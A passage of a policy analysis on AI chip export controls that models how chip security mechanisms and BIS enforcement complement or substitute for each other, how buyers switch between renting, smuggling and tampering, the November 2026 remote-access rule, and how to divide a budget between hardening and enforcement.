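The formula s + t leaves out two ways in which smuggling and tampering affect each other. One is breakage: a tamper response that destroys chips makes enforcement more valuable, because the buyer has to smuggle replacements. Suppose a chip costs 40, smuggling it costs 6 and tampering with it costs 10, and the tamper response destroys one chip in five. Each working chip then costs the buyer (40 + 6 + 10) / 0.8 = 70, which is 30 above the lawful price, compared with 16 if no chips broke. Adding 1 to the cost of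 smuggling each chip now adds 1.25 to the cost of each working chip.

Enforcement can also make tampering more expensive per chip, because the buyer spreads the cost of finding a weakness over the chips that get through. If investigators stop half the chips, that cost doubles for each one that gets through. These effects make chip security and enforcement partly complementary even on a route where both steps are necessary. They are weakest against a large buyer with a cheap software attack that doesn't damage the chips.

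### Old chips without mechanisms

None of this matters much while a buyer can smuggle chips without a security mechanism. If old and new chips are equally easy to smuggle, the buyer will choose the old ones and pay s rather than s + t. In the example, the buyer pays 6, however strong the mechanism on new chips is.

This cheaper route will become less attractive over time because newer chips do more computing with the same power and space. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a life of around three years, or an upgrade every two. Most of the old chips would still work by then. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year after hardware and memory failures. At that rate, 98% would still be running after four years.

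Suppose, with invented figures, that a given amount of compute from smuggled old chips costs 6 today, 9 in two years and 14 in four, as those chips become scarcer and fall further behind. The same compute costs 12 from domestically made chips and 16 from new chips that must be smuggled and unlocked, and these two prices stay constant. A buyer who can get domestic chips would use old chips for at least two years, then switch to domestic ones, and never pay to defeat a lock. A buyer who can't get them would still prefer old chips after four years. The lock would start to affect this second buyer only when old chips cost more than 16.

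A government can speed this up by verifying that chips declared broken or obsolete have really gone out of use, so that owners can't resell them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for treating advanced AI as a national security matter. These checks are enforcement work, but they make hardware security more useful because the lock on new chips begins to matter sooner.

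Chip turnover also hinders tampering. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if manufacturers fix known weaknesses in each new generation, attackers have to start again. A buyer who always wants recent chips would have to pay for new research roughly every two years.

### Reports and investigators

A location check that only reports adds no step for the final owner, whose chip keeps working. It gives investigators a lead. Let h be the share of missing chips that the hardware reports, and e the share of reports that investigators follow up. If every follow-up succeeds and investigators have no other leads, the chance of detection is

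h × e

The table shows what this means for a smuggler who would lose $60,000 per chip if caught, the figure in the earlier route-cost example.

| | h | e | Chance of detection | Expected loss per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% | $5,400 |
| Twice as much follow-up | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% | $10,800 |
| Perfect reporting | 1.0 | 0.1 | 10% | $6,000 |

Doubling the follow-up adds $5,400 to the smuggler's expected loss, while perfecting the hardware adds $600. A little more follow-up raises the loss in proportion to h, and a little more reporting raises it in proportion to e, so reports and investigators are complements. The government gains most by increasing whichever is scarcer.

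Investigators are probably scarcer than reports at BIS, since its agents already have more cases than they can handle. Reports would be cheap by comparison. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers that would check locations. That is well above the estimate Ansari cites, although both papers rely on the same study. But even the higher estimate is less than 5% of BIS's requested enforcement budget for 2027, and chipmakers would probably cover the cost.

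Avellar and Grunewald caution that verification mechanisms detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. They would use location checks first, then send an inspector or arrange a video inspection when something looks wrong. The mechanisms listed in the Chip Security Act also mostly produce reports, so the act's value would depend heavily on how many of those reports BIS could pursue.

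Better hardware can also save investigators' time by raising fewer false alarms. Suppose exporters have shipped 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 have gone missing. The hardware reports 900 of these, along with 1% of the 99,000 chips that are where they should be, making 1,890 reports. Investigators can check 189 of them, or 10%, and find 90 missing chips. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.1%, there are only 999 reports. The same investigators can check 19% of them and find 170 missing chips. In practice they would do better in both cases, because smugglers tend to move chips in batches and one visit can settle hundreds of reports.

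Tamper resistance matters for the same reason. A middleman who can make a chip appear to be in Malaysia lowers h. If such fakes cut h from 0.9 to 0.3, doubling the follow-up would bring the chance of detection to only 6% instead of 18%. Hardening can't help location checks catch chips that smugglers divert during shipping or storage, because a chip can't respond to a server until somebody installs it and connects it to a network. BIS would notice these diversions only if it had a list of chips that should have come online.

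Inspectors also need secure hardware. According to the Super Micro indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who only reads stickers could miss the deception. A chip is much harder to fake if it must be switched on and authenticate itself with its secret key, provided nobody has extracted the key.

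A location check complements investigators when it only reports, but partly replaces them when a failed check locks the chip. Ansari describes proposals for "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it can't prove that it is in a permitted place. Nobody has to follow up. With h at 0.9, nine out of ten missing chips would stop working unless their owners could defeat the lock, which brings back the cost t. Investigators would still be needed to catch the middlemen, who may have been paid before the chips stopped working.

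### Tamper evidence and inspections

Tamper evidence depends even more on enforcement than location reports do, because a broken seal sends no message. An owner who tampers with a chip faces an expected loss of

chance of inspection × chance that the inspector notices × loss on detection

If any of these factors is zero, their combined effect is also zero, so even a perfect seal does nothing about a chip that has already reached a Chinese data center.

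Where inspectors can get in, they don't have to examine every chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects checks for tampering to be easy if the chips are tamper-evident to begin with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes routine inspection of a random sample of tamper-evident enclosures, in its case around monitoring devices. If an owner has opened a share q of the chips, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is about

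1 − (1 − q)^n

If a tenth of the chips have been opened and inspectors randomly sample 30, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one opened chip. If they noticed only half of the marks left by tampering, the chance would still be 79%. An owner could easily escape detection after tampering with a few chips, but probably not after tampering with thousands.

BIS could also have the chips sent to the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing chips at random by serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip that had gone to China would be difficult to return in time. Data centers already swap out faulty chips, so the extra work would be small, and BIS could lend replacements. But BIS would need a register of chips and their owners, and staff who could recognize a counterfeit or a transferred serial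 number. These requests could substitute for location checks because they don't require any mechanism on the chip. If the chips were also tamper-evident, staff could check them for tampering at the same time.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* outlines a project to design a tamper-evident enclosure for AI accelerators that manufacturers could deploy within one to three years, and estimates that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years of work. It also notes that attackers have reportedly compromised some of the seals used to monitor nuclear treaties, so an undamaged seal does not prove that nobody has tampered with the chip.

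### The nuclear model

Ansari would require chips to show evidence of an attack by a state, but not to withstand one. Inspectors could find that evidence by examining chips, cutting some of them open, or noticing that a chip doesn't match its entry in a register.

Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines records of nuclear material with site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Tamper evidence is therefore only one part of the standard, which also relies on a register and on inspectors with a right of entry, both of which belong to enforcement.

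Ansari acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Detectors can pick up radioactive material at a border, but AI chips give off no such signal. The IAEA also works with the consent of the countries it inspects and can't impose penalties itself. China might give that consent under a treaty, especially if it could inspect American data centers in return, but it has no reason to help the United States enforce export controls against Chinese companies.

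Inspections can also miss undeclared sites. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA's early safeguards relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider a broad range of information about each country. Seals and site visits would have the same gap for chips, because they reveal what owners have done with declared chips but not where undeclared ones are. Satellite images, trade data and informants are better suited to finding a hidden data center.

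### Chip features as a supplement

Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on export controls and add chip security features to them. Sellers would need licenses that identify each chip and its recipient, and owners would have to report every resale or relocation. More officers would visit data centers, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm between visits that the declared chips were still there. Firmware updates would let chips check their location, require regular authorization, and shut down if somebody moved or tampered with them. They write that these features would reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips but are "not a complete replacement for export controls".

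This is sound advice, although "supplement" covers several different relationships. The cameras and records would give officers reports to pursue, so they multiply with enforcement. The locks would still have to be defeated after a chip was smuggled, and they could replace some enforcement, depending on how hard they are to defeat. A lock delivered by firmware alone may be only a small obstacle to a skilled buyer, because today's chips have little protection against physical attack.

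The paper's nonproliferation plan is also aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states, not at China, which would ideally guard its own chips as carefully. A terrorist group can't make its own AI chips, so that alternative doesn't limit how useful a lock can be. But the group may need only a few chips, and old ones could be enough.

The table classifies the main mechanisms by how they combine with enforcement.

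| Mechanism | Effect on the buyer or smuggler | Relation to enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| License lock, while old chips are plentiful | None, because the buyer pays s for an old chip | Complement: useful once enforcement makes old chips expensive |
| License lock, once most useful chips have one | Buyer pays s + t | Mostly a substitute |
| Tamper response that destroys chips | Buyer has to smuggle more chips | Complement |
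| Location check that only reports | Chance of detection is h × e | Complement |
| Location check that triggers a lock | Buyer pays s + t for most chips | Partial substitute |
| Tamper evidence | Expected loss depends on inspections | Complement, and worthless without inspections |

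## Whether buyers switch routes when one is closed

A government that closes one route to ungoverned compute gains little if buyers can switch to another at nearly the same cost. It gains more if the next route is already at capacity. The minimum formula leaves out this second case because it assumes every route can supply any quantity at a constant cost.

### When the cheap routes run out

Suppose a buyer wants 100,000 chips' worth of compute. Foreign data centers can rent out only 40,000 chips' worth, at a route cost of $3,000 per chip, and middlemen can smuggle in only 50,000 chips, at $6,000 each. The buyer gets the last 10,000 by tampering with governed chips, at $10,000 each. Home-made chips cost $12,000, and neither tampering nor home-made chips have a limit. On these invented figures, the buyer pays this much above the lawful price:

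(40,000 × $3,000) + (50,000 × $6,000) + (10,000 × $10,000) = $520 million

The minimum formula puts the total at only $300 million, because it has the buyer rent everything.

| What the government does | Buyer's extra cost, limited routes | Buyer's extra cost, minimum formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $520 million | $300 million |
| Raises tampering to $30,000 | $540 million | $300 million |
| Closes smuggling | $720 million | $300 million |
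| Closes renting | $800 million | $600 million |
| Closes renting and raises tampering to $30,000 | $900 million | $600 million |

Hardening now has some value, even though tampering is the most expensive of the three routes in use. It adds $20 million to the buyer's costs, all from the first $2,000 increase in the cost of tampering per chip, because the buyer switches to home-made chips once tampering costs more than $12,000. For small increases, the value of making a route more expensive is proportional to the number of chips that come through it. A one-dollar increase in the cost per chip costs this buyer $50,000 for smuggling and $10,000 for tampering.

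Under the minimum formula, closing smuggling costs the buyer nothing, but when renting is limited it costs the buyer $200 million. The formula slightly overestimates the effect of closing renting, the cheapest route, giving a cost of $300 million instead of the $280 million in the limited case. When renting is limited, only 40,000 chips have to move, but each costs $7,000 more instead of $3,000 more because smuggling is already full. Closing renting also raises the value of hardening from $20 million to $100 million, because half the buyer's compute then comes from tampering.

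These totals assume that sellers' prices don't depend on the buyer's alternatives. If data centers and smugglers knew that the buyer's next option was tampering, they could charge almost $10,000 too, and the buyer would pay nearly $1 billion. The most expensive route in use would then determine the price on every route, which is the reverse of the weakest-link rule. Raising the cost of tampering to $12,000 would make the buyer pay up to $200 million more, but most of that money would go to the data centers and smugglers. The smugglers would then have a reason to recruit more middlemen, so the limit of 50,000 might not last.

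A buyer can also go without some of the chips it wants. If compute were worth only $8,000 above the lawful price, this buyer would not tamper and would stop at 90,000 chips. Closing the rental route would cut that to 50,000. A closure achieves most in this case because it leaves the buyer with less compute instead of making compute more expensive.

Real routes probably have limited capacity. A data center can rent out only the chips it has and can power, and a smuggler needs front companies that suppliers will trust. Asking prices for H200 servers in mainland China tripled in a year, which also suggests that smugglers can't supply everyone at a constant cost. However, nobody has published figures for each route's capacity, and this year's limits may loosen as middlemen and builders respond.

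### How to tell switching from growth

Chinese demand for AI compute has grown so fast that use of every route could rise at once. An increase in smuggling after a new rule therefore doesn't prove that the rule caused it. To show switching, an analyst needs to find that use of the closed route fell and that use of another rose by more than it would have done anyway. The result can be expressed as a displacement rate:

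displacement rate = extra use of other routes / fall in use of the closed route

If rented compute fell by 40,000 chips' worth and smuggling rose by 10,000 chips more than expected, the displacement rate would be 25%.

Economists have measured this kind of switching among terrorists. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied what happened after American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. They used quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988, which gave them 20 quarters before the change and 64 after it. They sorted the attacks by type and estimated an equation for each:

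attacks of one type this quarter = a constant + effects of recent attacks of every type + c × policy + chance

The policy variable is 0 before screening with detectors began and 1 afterward, so c measures how much the number of attacks changed at that point. The model also includes recent attacks of every type to capture how one kind of attack affects another. The estimate of c was negative for skyjackings but positive for other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnappings, so terrorists appear to have substituted these for some of the skyjackings. Enders and Sandler found a similar pattern when the United States fortified its embassies, with fewer attacks on the embassies but more assassinations.

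People who want something badly tend to look for the nearest substitute. Counting only smuggled chips or only rented ones could therefore overstate the effect of a control, just as counting only attacks on the protected target would have overstated what the metal detectors achieved. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to chips, because kidnapping is a different act from skyjacking, with different risks and demands, whereas a rented H100 does the same calculations as a smuggled one. Chip buyers may switch more readily than terrorists did, unless the other routes are full.

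The design is also hard to copy for chip controls. Newspapers report most hostage-takings, but successful smuggling goes unreported. Screening began on a known date, while chip rules often come after months of rumors, with exceptions and grace periods. Only 17 quarters have begun since the first chip controls, which is too few to estimate effects among half a dozen routes, and BIS changed the rules several times in that period.

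### From weaker chips to smuggled ones

The clearest case of switching was the first response to the 2022 controls, Nvidia's sale of the A800 and H800. These chips existed because of the rule, so ordinary growth doesn't explain them. But their existence doesn't show how many buyers switched, or how many bought fewer chips because the new ones had slower links. As with the hostage-takers, the substitute was close to the original, and it came from the same seller.

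The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route with the rule that took effect on November 17, 2023. Smuggling is commonly thought to have then replaced the lost sales, which is plausible because a buyer who can get an H800 legally has little reason to pay a smuggler for an H100. CNAS's estimate of smuggling can't show whether it grew after the rule, because it covers only 2024 and has no matching figure for 2023. The takeover of Megaspeed within weeks of the rule is consistent with buyers switching to smuggling, but Megaspeed is one company, and much of its business was renting.

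Trade statistics cover more of the market. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, compares what countries report sending and receiving. It notes that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Most of that gap can be explained without smuggling. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

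The average price is better evidence. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues put the value of that year's suspicious trade at $11 billion or more. That is several times the gap of about $3 billion that Juniewicz found in Malaysian trade over the previous two years, although the figures cover different countries.

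This is evidence of growth, and it counts slightly against switching as the cause. Most of the increase came while Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad, so that part can't have been a response to the closing of that route. Higher demand or more expensive new servers could explain it. Rental capacity may also have been used up already, in which case buyers would have turned to smugglers without any rule change, as in the 100,000-chip example.

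### The growth of remote access

For a long time, Chinese developers could lawfully rent abroad the chips they could not import, because BIS had decided years earlier that renting them out wasn't an export. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Few people were thinking about training AI models at that time.

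China's best-known AI developers switched routes. The *Financial Times* found in November 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance and others were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers because export controls had made advanced chips hard to get in China, according to a Korean news report (Hwang, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*). A *Wall Street Journal* account, relayed in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), describes giant Malaysian data centers, from Johor to Senawang, that became a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

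These accounts include a motive for switching, which the trade statistics lack. But none of them measures how much compute the companies would have bought at home without the controls. Grunewald's estimate that smuggling and remote access together supply almost half of China's AI compute doesn't measure this either, because it covers only the share at one point in time. Some of the rental business would have come to Malaysia anyway. Hwang also attributes the country's data center boom to relatively cheap land and power, and a company with customers in Southeast Asia has reasons unrelated to the controls to run its models nearby.

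Chinese companies also reacted before the rule on renting came out. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarizes a Reuters story from November 12, four days before BIS released the rule. Three unnamed people said a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing capacity overseas, some companies had contacted data centers about reservations, and smaller developers were considering the same. The companies feared that a scandal over Jensen Huang's personal life would help the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January. If many companies did reserve capacity early, rentals just before the rule were unusually high, and a simple comparison of the months before and after would exaggerate the rule's effect.

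### The May 2026 guidance

A Chinese company could also have its foreign subsidiary buy chips for a data center abroad. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, states that this needs a license. The requirement applies to any company, wherever it is located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 is BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

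BIS had introduced the requirement in November 2023, along with the controls on the A800 and H800. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the requirement into a new system of worldwide licenses, but BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system. Exporters began to ask whether the old requirement had lapsed too, and a year later BIS told them it had not.

The guidance therefore clarified a closure that was already two and a half years old. If sales to Chinese subsidiaries fell afterward, some of the drop would be due to exporters correcting their misreading of the rules. An analyst who dated the closure to May 2026 would wrongly count that part as a response to a new closure. The guidance also told genuine data center operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice.

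The guidance did affect the choice between owning and renting chips. A Chinese subsidiary in Singapore could not buy restricted chips without a license, but it could still rent them from an independent data center there. Clearer rules on buying should therefore have pushed some demand toward renting, which BIS still allowed. The guidance includes no figures on buying or renting, and renting remained permitted for less than six months.

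### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule that closed this route took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to circumvent existing limits on American technology. Officials, at least, expected buyers to switch routes.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center outside the United States that will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies from the D:5 countries or Macau. BIS will decide case by case, so the rule makes lawful renting slower and less certain but does not end it. The rule does not apply to recommender systems, which online stores and social networks use to choose what to show each person. ByteDance's main business depends on such systems, and an official outside the data center would find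 it hard to tell whether the company was using rented chips to recommend videos or to train a language model.

Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for significant compute at 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

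TPP of an H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is more than the 570 chips it would take if each were right at the performance limit in the January rule on sales to China, because the H100 is well below that limit. For Nvidia's newer B300, which is about three and a half times as powerful as the H100, the threshold is only about 220 chips, or about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

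The threshold applies to linked data centers as a group. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single whole. Without this provision, an operator could avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. A buyer who wanted the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need more than 130 sites to keep each one under the threshold, and could not connect them to train a single large model. Running finished models is easier to divide among sites because each can answer its own users' requests, so the rule restricts training more than everyday use.

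An exporter needs the license only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use at the time of the transaction. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by refusing to look. BIS expects exporters and data centers to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. But a seller who checks carefully and misses a well-hidden Chinese parent may not have broken the rule. Finding that parent takes the same work as exposing a smuggler's front company, and BIS has few people to do it.

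If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later begins to provide significant compute to Chinese companies, its owner or operator must get a license. This rule matters because renting out compute leaves no shipment to inspect. The same chips can serve a Malaysian bank one month and a Chinese developer the next.

A second part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters report the shipments. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the reports are monthly. This part of the rule affects smuggling and diversion as well as renting, since all three use chips shipped to these countries. Hwang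 reports that an earlier plan also named Norway and South Africa. The final list omits them, but BIS can add countries later.

Data centers that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. An operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat is strongest for companies that want to expand with American chips, and weaker for operators that already have all the chips they need, at least until they have to replace them.

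### First reactions

The rule has already made it harder to add rental capacity. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop supplying the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule, and that data centers with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Four loans worth $7.8 billion in total face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026). Nobody has reported a cancelled loan. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

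This evidence concerns the supply of rented compute and doesn't show where the displaced customers went. A delayed loan also affects data centers that would have opened months or years from now. Nvidia had also begun to restrict the route. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported on November 7 that the company wanted foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. An analyst would have trouble separating the effect of that demand from the effect of the BIS rule that followed less than two weeks later.

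The data centers are trying to sell their chips. If the buyers are honest, chips that served Chinese customers will serve other customers. But if some buyers are front companies, the rule will have replaced renting, which kept the chips in a known building, with smuggling. Sales within the five countries now need a license unless the buyer is exempt, which should help if BIS learns about the sales.

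Some demand may move to routes that the rule doesn't cover. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, because chips that stay in the country are never exported. American officials could inspect such a site far more easily than one in Johor, but Chinese owners might hesitate to put their most important computing where Washington could shut it down. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train models at home and run them overseas. The threshold would allow this because it exempts small, separate sites, but training at home would increase demand in China for smuggled, licensed and Chinese-made chips.

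### Data that would show where demand goes

Each possible destination should leave different signs.

| Where demand goes | What should change |
|---|---|
| Smuggling | Higher resale premium in China; more expensive servers arriving from third countries |
| Small or unlinked data centers | Higher rents at sites under the threshold |
| Data centers in the United States | More building and leasing by Chinese-owned companies |
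| Home-made chips | Higher prices and longer waits for Huawei's chips |
| Nowhere, because buyers give up | Lower rents in Malaysia, with no rise on other routes |

Prices would be the quickest sign of whether buyers are switching, because they change within days and don't depend on smugglers reporting their sales. They could also show whether routes are at capacity. If Chinese demand moved to smuggling and the resale premium barely rose, smugglers would have had spare capacity, and the minimum formula would describe the market well. A jump in the premium to the cost of the next route would mean that smugglers had run out of capacity.

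Quantities are harder to get. BIS will learn from exporters' monthly reports how many chips go to American-owned companies in the five countries, but not who rents them. The reports also omit the foreign-owned data centers that officials suspect most. License applications will fill part of that gap for operators who choose to apply. Malaysia is considering a law that would make data centers disclose their operators and GPU imports, according to *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. With those figures, an analyst could subtract the number of chips running in Malaysia from the number that entered, to get a rough upper limit on how many had left or sat in storage.

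Comparing prices across countries would also help. If server prices in China rose after November while prices for the same servers in India or Europe stayed level, the rule would be a more likely cause than a worldwide shortage. The timing of the comparison matters, because the weeks before the rule include early reservations and the weeks after it include operators still within their 90 days. April to June 2027 will be the first full quarter with neither.

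## How to divide a budget between hardware security and enforcement

Congress and BIS have to set budgets before data from 2027 can show which routes buyers are using. The best division depends on what each route costs the buyer, how much the government must spend to raise that cost, and how long the spending takes to work.

### When the costs are known

In the worked example, each chip costs the buyer $3,000 above the lawful price if rented, $6,000 if smuggled, $10,000 if tampered with and $12,000 if home-made. Suppose the government needs 1 unit of budget to raise the cost of renting by $1,000 per chip, 2 units to do the same for smuggling and 4 for tampering, and can't change the cost of home-made chips. These figures are also invented.

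The buyer's cost rises only when every route tied for cheapest rises. The government should therefore spend on the cheapest route until it matches the next cheapest, then raise both together:

1. The first 3 units raise renting from 3 to 6, level with smuggling.
2. Adding 1 to the buyer's cost now takes 3 units, 1 for renting and 2 for smuggling. Another 12 units bring both routes to 10, level with tampering.
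3. All three routes now have to rise together, at 7 units for each 1. Another 14 units bring them to 12, the cost of home-made chips.

| Total budget | Renting | Smuggling | Tampering | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| 15 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 29 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 12 |

If a government spent all 12 units on hardening, the cost of tampering would rise to 13, but the buyer would still pay only 3. If it spent 4 units against each route, renting would cost 7, smuggling 8 and tampering 11, so the buyer would pay 7 instead of 9. Spending more than 29 units would bring no further benefit.

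The same calculation works for any number of routes. If adding 1 to the cost of route i takes ki units, the budget needed to make the buyer pay C is

k1 × max(0, C − c1) + ... + kn × max(0, C − cn)

for any C up to the cost of the cheapest fixed route. With C at 9, this gives (1 × 6) + (2 × 3) + (4 × 0) = 12.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) derives a similar rule for a company defending a computer network. If the attacker has only one target, the company does best to choose the boundary that is easiest to defend and spread its whole budget along it so that crossing costs the attacker the same at every point. Stretches that are harder to defend get proportionally more money, just as tampering gets four times as much as renting in the last stage of the example.

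The rule doesn't determine how large the budget should be. Each unit spent raises the buyer's cost by 1 in the first stage, a third in the second and a seventh in the third. A government willing to spend up to 5 units to raise the buyer's cost by 1 would stop at a budget of 10 and never pay for hardening, although hardening could still raise the buyer's cost.

### When the costs are uncertain

Nobody knows these costs exactly. Suppose the government thinks there is a 60% chance that renting is the cheapest route, a 30% chance that smuggling is, and a 10% chance that tampering is. If it adds a small amount to the cost of tampering, the buyer's cost rises on average by a tenth of that amount, because the buyer pays more only if tampering is the cheapest route.

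The gain from raising any route by a little is therefore the probability that it is the cheapest. Dividing by the budget needed gives the return on each unit:

return = probability that the route is cheapest / units needed to add 1

| Route | Probability of being cheapest | Units needed to add 1 | Return per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Smuggling | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Tampering | 0.1 | 4 | 0.025 |

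The next unit of the budget should go to renting, where it does 24 times as much as it would on hardening. As renting becomes more expensive, it is less likely to be the cheapest route, and the other routes become more likely to be. The government should keep moving money to the highest return until the returns are equal. If home-made chips were certain to cost more than the other routes, the returns would be equal, at 1/7 each, when the other three routes had probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 of being the cheapest. Tampering would then be the most likely weak point, as it should be, because it is the most expensive to fix.

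Hardening can be worthwhile even when tampering is probably not the buyer's cheapest route. Suppose the government has spent 12 units and the buyer pays 9, but there is a 10% chance that someone will find a flaw that cuts the cost of tampering from 10 to 2. The buyer then pays (0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × 2) = 8.3 on average. Testing that halved the chance of such a flaw would raise the average to 8.65. Spending three more units on countering renting and smuggling would raise it by 0.9, or 0.3 per unit, so testing is the better use of money if it costs less than about 1.2 units.

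A cheap mechanism can also be worth funding at low probabilities. The return for tampering is only 0.025 because raising its cost by 1 takes 4 units. If that increase took half a unit, the return would be 0.2, higher than for smuggling.

The formula also works if the government knows every cost but the cheapest route differs between buyers. If renting is cheapest for buyers who account for 60% of demand, smuggling for 30% and tampering for 10%, adding 1 to the cost of tampering raises the average buyer's cost by 0.1. Shares of demand replace the probabilities, and the returns are the same as before. When the cheap routes are full, shares of supply can be used instead. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, with 40% rented, 50% smuggled and 10% unlocked by tampering, the returns would be 0.4, 0.25 and 0.025.

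A government may also care about some buyers more than others. If the buyers who tamper include military laboratories, and the government counts their compute as ten times as important as an ordinary company's, the return on hardening rises from 0.025 to 0.25, which is more than the 0.15 for smuggling but less than the 0.6 for renting.

These returns hold only for small changes, such as hiring one more investigator. A half-finished lock protects nothing, so a hardware project has to be judged as a whole, by comparing what the buyer would pay on average with and without the finished mechanism.

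### Waiting to see where buyers go

Under the rules so far, a government divides its budget once. It can also wait to see which route buyers use and then spend on that one. Two papers in computer security show when this works.

Böhme and Moore (2010) call their model the iterated weakest link. A defender faces a list of threats and can block each one by paying for a specific defense. The defender knows what the defenses cost but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to block, and the attacker uses the cheapest remaining attack if it is profitable. The defender can block that attack in the next round.

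One paper compares a defender who has to choose every defense at the start with one who can add more later. In its example, there are 25 threats, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

| | No uncertainty | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses, all chosen at the start | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Defenses at the start, if more can follow | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
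| Share of rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |

A defender who has only one chance to buy defenses will buy an extra one as insurance when slightly uncertain about which threats matter, but will give up when the uncertainty is large. A defender who can add defenses later buys fewer at first and learns from attacks where the weak points are. With moderate uncertainty, this second defender suffers more attacks but gets a return of 52.8% on security spending, compared with 31.2% for the first, because less of the money goes to threats that never materialize.

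Fraud on British payment cards followed this pattern. When banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals began withdrawing money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection and making purchases without the card present. The banks had expected some of this, but not so quickly. Many then issued card readers that check the PIN for online transactions.

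Barth and colleagues prove a more general result about a defender who starts with no knowledge of the network, sees which path each attack takes, and gradually moves money from unused paths to used ones. Over many attacks, the attacker's average profit against this defender approaches what it would be against the best fixed defense designed with complete knowledge of the network. This defender can do better than the fixed defense if the attacker ignores some paths, because the fixed defense also spends money protecting those.

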